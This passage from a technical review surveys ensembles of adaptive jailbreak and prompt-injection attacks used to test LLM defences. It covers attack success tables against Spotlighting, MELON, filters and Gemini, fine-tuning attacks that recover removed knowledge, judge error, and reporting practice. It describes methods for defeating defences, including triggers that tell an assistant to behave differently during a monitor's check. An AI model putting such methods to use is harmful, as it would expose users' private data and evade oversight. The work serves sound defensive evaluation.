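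- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. Over many such sessions, training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely.
- **Evolutionary search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search may use up to 800 queries.
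- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the assistant's actions after each attempt, but did not know whether a defence was in place.

The researchers picked one or two families for each defence:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks used | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search, people | 99% |
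| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search, people | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | Reinforcement learning, gradients | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search, people | 96% |
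| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | Search, people | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search, people | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search, people | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Search, people | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| MELON | Looks for tool use that continues without the user's request | Search, people | 95% |

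Most figures are the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded, but Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted. The two prompting defences and the four filters were applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON to Llama 3.3 70B. The tests also differ between defences, so the table is not a ranking. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without any defence.

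Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues compared their search with a fixed injection from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing assistants. The first figure in each cell below is the success rate of the fixed attack and the second is that of the search:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
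|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% | 5%, 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% | 1%, 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21%, 95% | 0%, 69% | 4%, 99% |

The most striking contrast, 1% against 99%, comes from Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injections. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, and the search worked less often there than on the other models. Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would break GPT-5 Mini as well. They did not test this, but it is plausible because they ran the search only once per test case and its results varied a lot between runs.

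The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the language model writing the attacks had no information about the defence, and in 95% when it had a description of the defence. The more informed attacks included instructions for the assistant to behave differently during MELON's check.

#### People against the search

People and the search both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 20. This comparison favours people because it counts hundreds of participants as one attacker. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search's 69%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage therefore comes from combining many people. A crowd of attackers is an attack ensemble whose members differ in knowledge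 and imagination. A fairer comparison would also combine many independent runs of the search.

#### A portfolio rather than a union

Nasr and colleagues chose from a portfolio the attacks they thought most likely to break each defence, then adapted them. AutoAttack instead uses a union of fixed attacks. Choosing attacks for each defence suits the researchers' aim of refuting claims of robustness.

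It is less suitable for comparing defences, because a lower success rate may reflect a poorer choice of attack. It also gives little information about how well different attacks complement each other. For example, nobody ran reinforcement learning on the filters, so an evaluator can't tell from the results whether it would succeed in the cases where the search failed.

### Rewarding variety in automated attacks

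A search that keeps only its highest-scoring attempts tends to end up with many versions of one idea. The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues counters this with an algorithm called MAP-Elites. It divides the attempts into cells by length and diversity, and keeps the best attempt in each cell c:

$$e(c)=\arg\max_{x:\ \mathrm{cell}(x)=c}\ \mathrm{score}(x)$$

Suppose the search produces three short attempts that score 8, 7 and 7, and a long one that scores 4. Keeping the best two overall would leave two short attempts, perhaps with nearly the same wording. If the cells depend only on length, MAP-Elites keeps the short attempt that scored 8 and the long one that scored 4. Later changes to the long one may lead to a successful attack that editing the short ones would not have produced.

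MAP-Elites brought a modest gain, doing better than a simpler evolutionary search in a few settings. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the exact choice of algorithm matters much.

Attacks with varied wording also aren't necessarily complementary, because a hundred of them may all succeed on the same requests. An evaluator can instead use AutoAE's greedy rule to choose among the finished attacks. The success records it uses have to come from models similar to the one under test, because an attack can quickly lose its value, as the example of LLM-Adaptive shows.

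### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Shi and colleagues tested Gemini with simulated conversations that contain private data, such as a passport number. The attacker sends the user an email or calendar invitation containing a trigger, which is text meant to make Gemini send the private data to the attacker. Gemini reads the trigger when the user asks for a summary. A script then checks whether Gemini made the tool call the attacker wanted, with the right data, so the test doesn't need a fallible judge.

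The researchers built four automated attacks:

- **Actor-Critic** uses one language model to propose triggers and another to suggest improvements. It needs the probability that Gemini will make the harmful call.
- **Beam Search** adds random tokens to a trigger and keeps those that raise the same probability.
- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** develops several lines of natural-language triggers, drops the weak ones and needs only Gemini's output.
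- **Linear Generation** rewrites successful triggers for new situations. It can produce thousands of them, so the researchers used it mainly to make training data.

On a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of the first three attacks succeeded in over 70% of test conversations in every setting. Finding a highly successful trigger cost less than $10.

A defence that stops one kind of trigger may miss another. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the random tokens from Beam Search. Triggers from Actor-Critic and TAP read like ordinary writing, and the best attack still succeeded in more than 90% of conversations with the filter in place.

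Shi and colleagues also compared adaptive attacks, which they developed against each defence, with attacks they developed on the undefended model. The adaptive attack did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight. They suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without making the model robust, much as gradient masking does for images. An ensemble should therefore include both kinds of attack, for the same reason that the 2019 guidelines recommend transfer attacks.

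Google DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. A set of 1,799 prompts with triggers from Gemini 2.0 had succeeded 92% of the time on that model but succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New attacks on Gemini 2.5 gave a less reassuring result:

| Where the trigger was | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
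| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of test conversations in which the best trigger worked. The paper reports an average reduction of about 47%, which the table shows is in percentage points. But the success rate of the strongest attack fell by 46 points for email and by only 5 for the calendar. Training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. An evaluator who used only Beam Search would have concluded that the training had worked perfectly for the calendar.

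The rule for combining results also depends on what the attacker knows. For a jailbreak, the attacker knows the request and can choose a different attack for each one, so it makes sense to count a request as broken if any attack succeeds. In the Gemini test, the attacker writes one trigger without seeing the conversation. Suppose trigger A works in 40 of 100 conversations and trigger B in 35 others. At least one trigger works in 75% of conversations, but an attacker who can send only one succeeds in at most 40%. The combined result is therefore the success rate of the best single trigger, just as an attack on a whole graph has to use a single altered graph.

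### Attacks on weights and activations

Anyone who can download a model's weights can also change them. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that change a model's weights or activations (the values it computes while processing text) with attacks that change only its input. They produced 65 versions of Llama 3 8B using methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, then tried to recover that knowledge with 11 attacks. Five of the attacks changed the input, two changed the activations and four changed the weights.

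The method that best removed the knowledge while keeping other abilities reduced the model's score on a biology test from 70% to 26%. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best attack on weights or activations raised it to 66%. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the model, although none of the five input attacks could recover it.

Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, was especially effective. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. The same was true on 60 of 65 when the UK AI Security Institute used a private input attack that the defence team had not seen. Fine-tuning may therefore give a rough ceiling on what an undiscovered prompt could achieve. The evidence is weaker than it would be from 65 independent models, because all the versions come from one base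 model and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs.

To see how much the 11 attacks differed, Che and colleagues also calculated how much each one raised each model's score. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation, so adding another attack that follows one of these patterns may reveal little. But the analysis used only each model's total score, so it can't show whether two attacks with the same pattern recovered answers to the same questions.

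The researchers used the results of four attacks to predict how well the strongest input attack would do on each model. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 when they used only input attacks to 0.83 when they could also use attacks on weights and activations. The best sets usually included attacks from several families.

Fine-tuning attacks belong in the ensemble if the model's weights are public, and *TamperBench* (2026) provides a toolkit that runs many of them under standard conditions. They fall outside the threat model if users can reach the model only through a website or an API. An evaluator should report a successful fine-tuning attack separately, as a warning, because it does not prove that a working prompt exists.

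### What laboratories do

Google DeepMind first tested Gemini by hand and then added automated attacks. Shi and colleagues report that manual testing found the first successful injections in their tests. It could not keep up as the models changed, and each test had to be repeated many times because the models' answers varied randomly. The researchers still consider manual testing valuable alongside their automated attacks.

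In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with both single messages and longer conversations, with and without the safety instructions that its own website adds. The instructions improved the handling of harmful requests in both formats. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", though this does not rule one out.

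Newer models resist injections far better than those of a year earlier. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an independent summary of Anthropic's results, reports that in tests of assistants that control a web browser, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 80.41% without added safeguards and 7.43% with them. For Claude Mythos Preview, an attack succeeded in one of 148 cases without safeguards and in none with them. By testing both ways, a developer can learn whether the protection comes from the model or from the added safeguards. For coding assistants, Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, cites success rates for adaptive attacks of 0.41% on Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% on Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

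These low rates make variety more important, because when known attacks almost always fail, the remaining risk comes mainly from attacks that nobody has included in the tests. Almost any reasonable test will find the problem if an attack succeeds half the time. *The Attacker Moves Second*, written partly by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends that laboratories continue to use human attackers and tell them about every defence in the system.

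### A test plan for one assistant

An evaluator might test an office assistant that reads a user's email and calendar and can send messages. The assistant runs on a closed model, and a filter screens incoming text. The evaluator can see output probabilities and switch the filter off, but has no access to the weights. A stranger might attack the assistant by planting text in an email to steal private data, and a user might attack it by asking for help with something harmful. These two attackers control different text and have different goals, so each needs a separate ensemble and a separate result.

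| Attack | Ensemble | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Old triggers and jailbreaks | Both | They cost little and reveal whether an update has reopened an old weakness |
| Natural-language tree search | Injection | This was the strongest attack on Gemini 2.5, and its triggers look like ordinary text |
| Random-token search | Injection | It finds strings that neither a person nor a language model would write |
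| Triggers developed with the filter off | Injection | The filter may give an adaptive search misleading feedback |
| Requests in several languages | Jailbreak | Hidden State Guard worked poorly against them |
| Requests inside harmless-looking tasks | Jailbreak | These worked best on o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Conversations over many turns | Jailbreak | A check on single messages may miss a gradual change of direction |
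| Evolutionary search that rewards variety | Both | It can adapt to this assistant, and separate runs may find different weaknesses |
| People who know the defences | Both | They can invent an approach that the programs lack |

An evaluator with a tight budget should drop random-token search first, since it was the weakest of the three attacks on Gemini 2.5. The evaluator should keep at least one attack from each of the other rows, even if two multi-turn attacks have the highest individual scores.

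For injections, the evaluator develops triggers on one set of conversations and tests them on another. A script checks the log for messages that send the private data to the attacker's address. The threat model has to state how many emails the attacker may send. If the limit is one, the result is the success rate of the best trigger. If the limit is two, the evaluator has to place both emails in the same inbox, because one may interfere with the other or alert the assistant to the other.

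For jailbreaks, the evaluator starts with the old prompts, the translations and the disguised tasks, which take little effort to run. Requests for which these all fail go to the multi-turn attacks and the evolutionary search, and people work on whatever is left. A judge has to confirm each success before a request leaves the queue. People should also receive a few requests for which the programs have already found a working attack, because someone who sees only the hardest cases gets little feedback about what works.

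The evaluator then writes at least one attack tailored to this assistant. For example, if the filter reads only the first part of a long email, the trigger should go near the end. The evaluator can also tailor an attack by giving the evolutionary search a full description of the filter, as was done against MELON.

The developer adds newly successful attacks to the old triggers and jailbreaks used to test the next version of the assistant. If the developer also trains on these attacks, resistance to them becomes much weaker evidence of robustness, as it did with the old triggers for Gemini 2.5. The developer should therefore keep some successful attacks out of training and rerun every search on each new version.

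## Counting successes when attacks are many and judges make mistakes

Counting an input as broken after a single success is accurate only if every success is real. With language models, a fallible judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the same prompt may get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. An evaluator who keeps the best result from many attempts therefore also counts any attempt the judge wrongly marked as a success.

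### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a model handles every request safely, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses as harmful. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.64$$

With 100 requests, the judge flags about 100 of the 5,000 responses, so about 64 requests count as broken although the model never gave a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar calculation, in which a 1% error rate produces an apparent success rate of 39.5% over 50 attempts.

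In practice, a judge's mistakes may cluster on certain requests. If the judge always misreads safe responses to the same two requests in a hundred and makes no other errors, the share of requests wrongly counted as successes stays at 2% however many attempts are made. An evaluator can check how much mistakes cluster by running the judge on many safe responses to the same request.

The average over attempts is much less sensitive. If α is the true share of successful attempts, the share that the judge flags is

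$$\mathrm{flagged}=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is its false-alarm rate. A 2% false-alarm rate can add at most two points to this average, however many attempts there are. The evaluator can also correct for it: if the judge flags 5% of responses and catches 90% of real successes, α is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 3.4%. Correcting the best-of-50 figure is harder because it depends on how the errors cluster.

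False alarms also mean that measured robust accuracy is no longer an upper bound on the true value, which is the guarantee that makes image ensembles useful. Adding an attack that never works can make a safe model look vulnerable.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges against human labels. Researchers ran five attacks on four open models, and people rated 6,642 responses that an automated judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. On a balanced sample of 2,746 of these, four other judges did little better than chance on average. Judges do better on ordinary output, which includes many obvious refusals, but a best-of-many count relies on the flagged responses.

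The judging errors mattered most for Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a prompt's characters and may try 10,000 versions. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack, but it fell to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed. This correction is rough because an attack is more likely to have really succeeded on a request with several flagged responses than on a request with one. If each flag has an independent 30% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one real success is 30% with one flag and 83% with five.

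### JailMeter and the accuracy of judges

Role-play, code and disclaimers around an answer can mislead a judge. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, describe a judge that strips this material away before deciding. It uses a language model in several roles:

1. Split the response into short passages.
2. Select the passages that help to answer the original request.
3. Score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and use written feedback to improve it.
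4. Stop when the combined score no longer rises, then decide whether the selected text fully answers the request.

The combined score is s_rel − β(1 − s_con), where s_rel is relevance, s_con is conciseness and the recommended β is 0.5.

Huang and colleagues tested JailMeter on 330 responses from GPT-4o-mini to 11 kinds of jailbreak, leaving out plain refusals. JailMeter agreed with the human labels on 97.27%. The published precision and recall imply that 73 of the attacks had succeeded and 257 had failed, and give these error counts:

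| Judge | Failed attacks flagged, of 257 | Successes missed, of 73 | Chance of a false alarm in ten failed attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 5 | 4 | 18% |
| JailMeter, small version | 9 | 7 | 30% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 54 | 11 | 91% |
| JailbreakRadar's judge | 233 | 1 | Nearly 100% |
| JailMeter running on Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 68 | 0% |

JailMeter's false-alarm rate is thus about 2%, the same as in the worked example. Even a very good judge is not accurate enough to justify counting the best of 50 attempts without further checks. The estimate is based on only five errors, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.6% to 4.5%, and the chance of a false alarm over 50 attempts could be anywhere from 27% to 90%. These rates apply to failed attacks that did not end in a plain refusal. If the model refuses outright four times in five, and the judge never flags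 a refusal, the chance of a false alarm over 50 attempts falls from 64% to about 18%.

The comparison favours JailMeter because the human labels follow its definition of success, a complete answer to the request, while some of the other judges test for any breach of a safety policy. JailMeter's accuracy also depends on the model that runs it, and fell to 91.21% when GPT-4o replaced the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

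JailMeter needs about ten model calls and 54 seconds per response. At that rate, judging 5,000 responses one after another would take about three days. The small version, a single model trained to imitate the full procedure, needs one call and 19 seconds.

### Checking the successes

**A stricter second judge** needs to review only the responses that the first one flagged. If it accepts a tenth of the first judge's false alarms, the chance that at least one gets through in 50 attempts falls from 64% to about 10%. If it accepts half of them, the chance is still 39%. Shared errors are a concern. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, and that a judge's accuracy could be as low as 17% on responses that all the other judges had misread. A second judge also rejects some real successes. If two judges each catch 90% of these independently,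 both accept only 81%, which makes the model look safer than it is.

**A human check of the flagged responses** would mean reading about 100 responses in the worked example instead of 5,000, and reviewers could move on from a request after confirming one success. But they have to read disturbing material, and they need a precise definition of success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work, whereas Huang and colleagues require a complete answer. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the unflagged responses to look for successes the judge missed.

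**A held-out judge** is a judge that the attacks don't use. It helps when a search is guided by another judge's scores, because the search may find responses that the other judge wrongly flags as successes. Adding a held-out judge means the evaluator has two judges to validate. The search may also stop at a response that its own judge flags but the held-out judge rejects. Collecting several flagged responses per request before stopping reduces this risk but takes more queries.

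### Four quantities called attack success rate

Papers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities. Suppose an attack gets ten attempts at each of 100 requests. It succeeds in 50 of the 1,000 attempts, and those successes are spread across 20 requests.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Successful attempts divided by all attempts | 5% |
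| Success on one request over repeated attempts | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is the chance per attempt | 40% if p is 5% |
| Success of one attack, averaged over requests | Requests that this attack breaks at least once, divided by all requests | 20% |
| Success over all attacks | Requests that at least one attack breaks, divided by all requests | 20% to 60% with three such attacks |

If each attempt had the same 5% chance of success on every request, the attack would break about 40 of the 100 requests. It broke only 20, so its successes are concentrated on easier requests.

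The last row has a range because, as with attacks on images, the total depends on overlap. It is 20% if all three attacks break the same requests, 48.8% if their successes are independent and 60% if no two attacks break the same request. In general, with r_a for the success rate of attack a and U for the share that at least one attack breaks,

$$\max_a r_a\ \le\ U\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \sum_a r_a\Big)$$

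In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps revising a prompt until another model complies, with three sets of instructions. On Mistral-7B, the three versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of 100 requests. At least one version succeeded on 88% of the requests, though the individual rates would have allowed anything from 69% to 100%.

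Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparisons between unlike quantities, or on measurements that do not capture what they should. Comparing one attack's best of 100 attempts with another's single attempt is a mistake of the first kind, even with a perfect judge.

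### How much results change with the conditions

Chance alone can change the result for a single prompt. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten responses to each of the 10,329 prompts from each of 20 open models. A judge scored every response from 0 to 1. Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but for nearly one in five the scores ranged from 0 to 1. Some of this variation may come from the judge. Angell and colleagues report the mean of the ten scores as a jailbreak's strength and the maximum as its success, which separates the typical result from the worst one.

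The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. They judged the results in three ways: by checking for the absence of refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with the model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. These are the shares of requests broken, averaged over the three models:

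| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Of 50 final responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but also no help with the request. The Qwen3-30B column is not fully reliable either, because the same model wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search, and nobody formally tested its verdicts against human labels.

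The number of attempts had a similar effect. DeepInception, with one response per request, succeeded on 32% of requests to the model Vicuna, while an attack that rewords the request succeeded on 64% using five separate searches. When both attacks could produce at most five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%. Rewording also went from five searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

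Operating conditions also affect the success rate. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They tested seven open models, three attacks and five system prompts describing personality traits, again with 50 AdvBench requests. They turned random sampling off, so chance could not explain the differences. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality produced a higher success rate than using no system prompt.

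The largest increase was on Llama-2-7B, where a "conscientious" personality raised one attack's success from 2% to 58% of requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, another attack's success fell from 54% to 2% under one personality. No trait was consistently safe or unsafe. Everyday roles had similar effects. On a model where the attack normally succeeded on 14% of requests, the role of philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, and the role of performance engineer lowered it by 10.

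The increases are stronger evidence than the decreases because Park and colleagues prepared every attack without a system prompt. A lower rate may mean only that the attack didn't suit the added prompt, and an attacker could adapt it. A deployer should run the ensemble with the system prompt that users will face. If customers can write their own system prompts, the evaluation has to cover a range of them.

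### Reporting every configuration

Maple and colleagues want papers to list the success rate for every configuration of an attack that the researchers tried, together with the best rate, the mean and the share of requests that at least one configuration broke. They also propose a Variant Sensitivity Measure,

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\mathrm{best}-\mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{best}}$$

which is 0 if all configurations do equally well and close to 1 if only a few work. Besides PAIR, they tested bijection learning, which teaches the model a code through examples and then sends the request in that code.

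| Attack and model | Configurations | Mean | Best | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues argue that even a worst-case analysis needs the last column as well as the best configuration's rate, because an attacker can use a different configuration for each request.

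That column probably overstates how much the configurations differ, because the attacker gets up to 36 attempts there and only one in the "best" column. Running the best configuration 36 times would be a fairer comparison. The judge was HarmBench's classifier, which counted 54 of 257 failed attacks as successes in JailMeter's test. The configuration that reached 81% on Mistral-7B also leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so those requests were not in code. Without a test of the plain requests, it is unclear how much the attack added.

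VSM has its own weakness, because it depends on which configurations the researchers include. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded, and leaving them out would lower VSM without changing the threat. The full list of results is therefore more useful than VSM.

### How success grows with more attempts

A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of breaking within 90 independent attempts and 98% within 400. For a set of n requests with different chances p_i, the expected share broken within K attempts is

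$$S(K)=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^K$$

Easy requests break early, and further progress then depends on the hardest ones. DeepInception's results on Vicuna fit this pattern. If every request had the same 32% chance of breaking on each attempt, five attempts would break about 85% of them, but they broke only 66%.

Repeating a request can succeed without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, unchanged, at an ordinary sampling setting. In the main test, with one attempt each, none had succeeded under any judge. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. An informal human reading gave about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, and much of the apparent rise to 100% came from judging errors.

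The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose attack A always breaks the same 40% of requests and never breaks the rest, while each attempt by attack B has an independent 10% chance of breaking any request. A's success rate stays at 40%, while B's rises from 10% after one attempt to about 65% after ten. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports such a reversal in tests on GPT-4.1-mini.

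Predicting S(K) for large K requires an assumption about how p varies across requests. Assuming a Beta distribution leads to a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unbroken requests by roughly the same factor. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes this. It writes p as e^(−E), where E measures how strongly the model resists a request, and finds that E roughly follows a bell curve. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, E has a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76, so a typical request breaks on 1.2% of attempts and one that is two standard deviations harder breaks on 0.04%. Under this model, each further tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by a larger factor than the last, so a power law fitted to a few attempts would underestimate success at large K.

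Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 altered versions of each prompt and used it to predict the results for up to 10,000. A separate run supported these predictions, which also held with a second judge and on new prompts. This is good evidence that the model works for repeated random changes to a prompt, but the tests covered only five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Biroli's model doesn't cover attacks such as PAIR that learn from earlier failures.

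Extrapolation is least certain for requests that have never broken. Suppose half of all requests break easily, and the rest all have the same chance of breaking per attempt, either zero or 1 in 10,000. After 100 attempts on each request, the expected success rates in these two cases are 50.0% and 50.5%, too close for an ordinary test to tell apart. After 10,000 attempts, they are 50% and 82%. For a single request, 100 failures in a row are still compatible with a 3% chance of success per attempt at the usual 95% confidence level, and at that rate success within 1,000 attempts is almost certain.

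The judge's false alarms set another limit. If they are independent, a rate of 0.01% gives a 63% chance of at least one in 10,000 attempts. Without human checks, a curve that climbs towards 100% may be a forecast of false alarms rather than successful attacks.

### Worst-case and cost-weighted figures

A worst-case figure counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds within the budget. A cost-weighted figure also considers how harmful the answer is and how many attackers would pay for it:

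$$\mathrm{expected\ harm}=\sum_i h_i\,q(c_i)$$

Here h_i is the harm from request i, c_i is the cost of the cheapest attack that breaks it, and q(c) is the share of attackers willing to spend c. Setting q and every h_i to 1 for broken requests gives the worst-case count.

Worst-case harm and expected harm can rank models differently. Suppose attackers can break 10 of 100 equally harmful requests on model A for $1 each, and 30 on model B for $1,000 each. In the worst case, A is safer because fewer requests can be broken. But if every attacker would spend $1 per request and only 1% would spend $1,000, the expected harm, counted in broken requests, is 10 for A and 0.3 for B.

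One argument for the worst-case figure is that attackers share what they find. Once someone publishes a working prompt, others can reuse it with almost no effort, so the estimate of c_i is no longer right. The share q is also a guess about people the evaluator has never met. For the most severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, one success may be enough.

The case for weighting by cost is that the worst-case figure rises with every attack and attempt, and may approach 100% for every model, making it useless for choosing between them. The worst-case figure also doesn't reflect the benefit of defences that only make attacks slower or more expensive, such as query limits, although these may stop most misuse.

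For severe harms, a deployer should use the worst case at the largest budget it can test. For frequent but limited harms, such as insults or spam, it should use a cost-weighted figure. An evaluator who doesn't know the deployer's situation should publish the success rate at several budgets. Readers can't reconstruct these rates from a single number, but they can use them to find a worst-case figure or apply their own costs.

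### What a report should state

Nguyen and colleagues and Maple and colleagues both give reporting recommendations. Together with the problems above, they suggest that a report should include:

- the definition of success, and whether each percentage counts attempts or requests
- the exact requests, model version, system prompt and sampling settings
- the number of attempts and separate searches for each attack, its rule for stopping, and its use of other models
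- the judge's version and instructions, its error rates on human-labelled responses to the same attacks, and whether any attack consulted it
- the number of counted successes that people confirmed
- the result of every attack on every request, which lets readers calculate overlaps
- the success rate and cost at several budgets
- the result of sending the unmodified requests the same number of times
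- the variation between complete runs of the whole evaluation, since many responses within one run do not show it

A result could then read, "Three attacks, each with up to 50 attempts per request, broke 31 of 100 requests, and two people confirmed a harmful answer to each of the 31. The best single attack broke 18. Sending each unmodified request 150 times broke 6."
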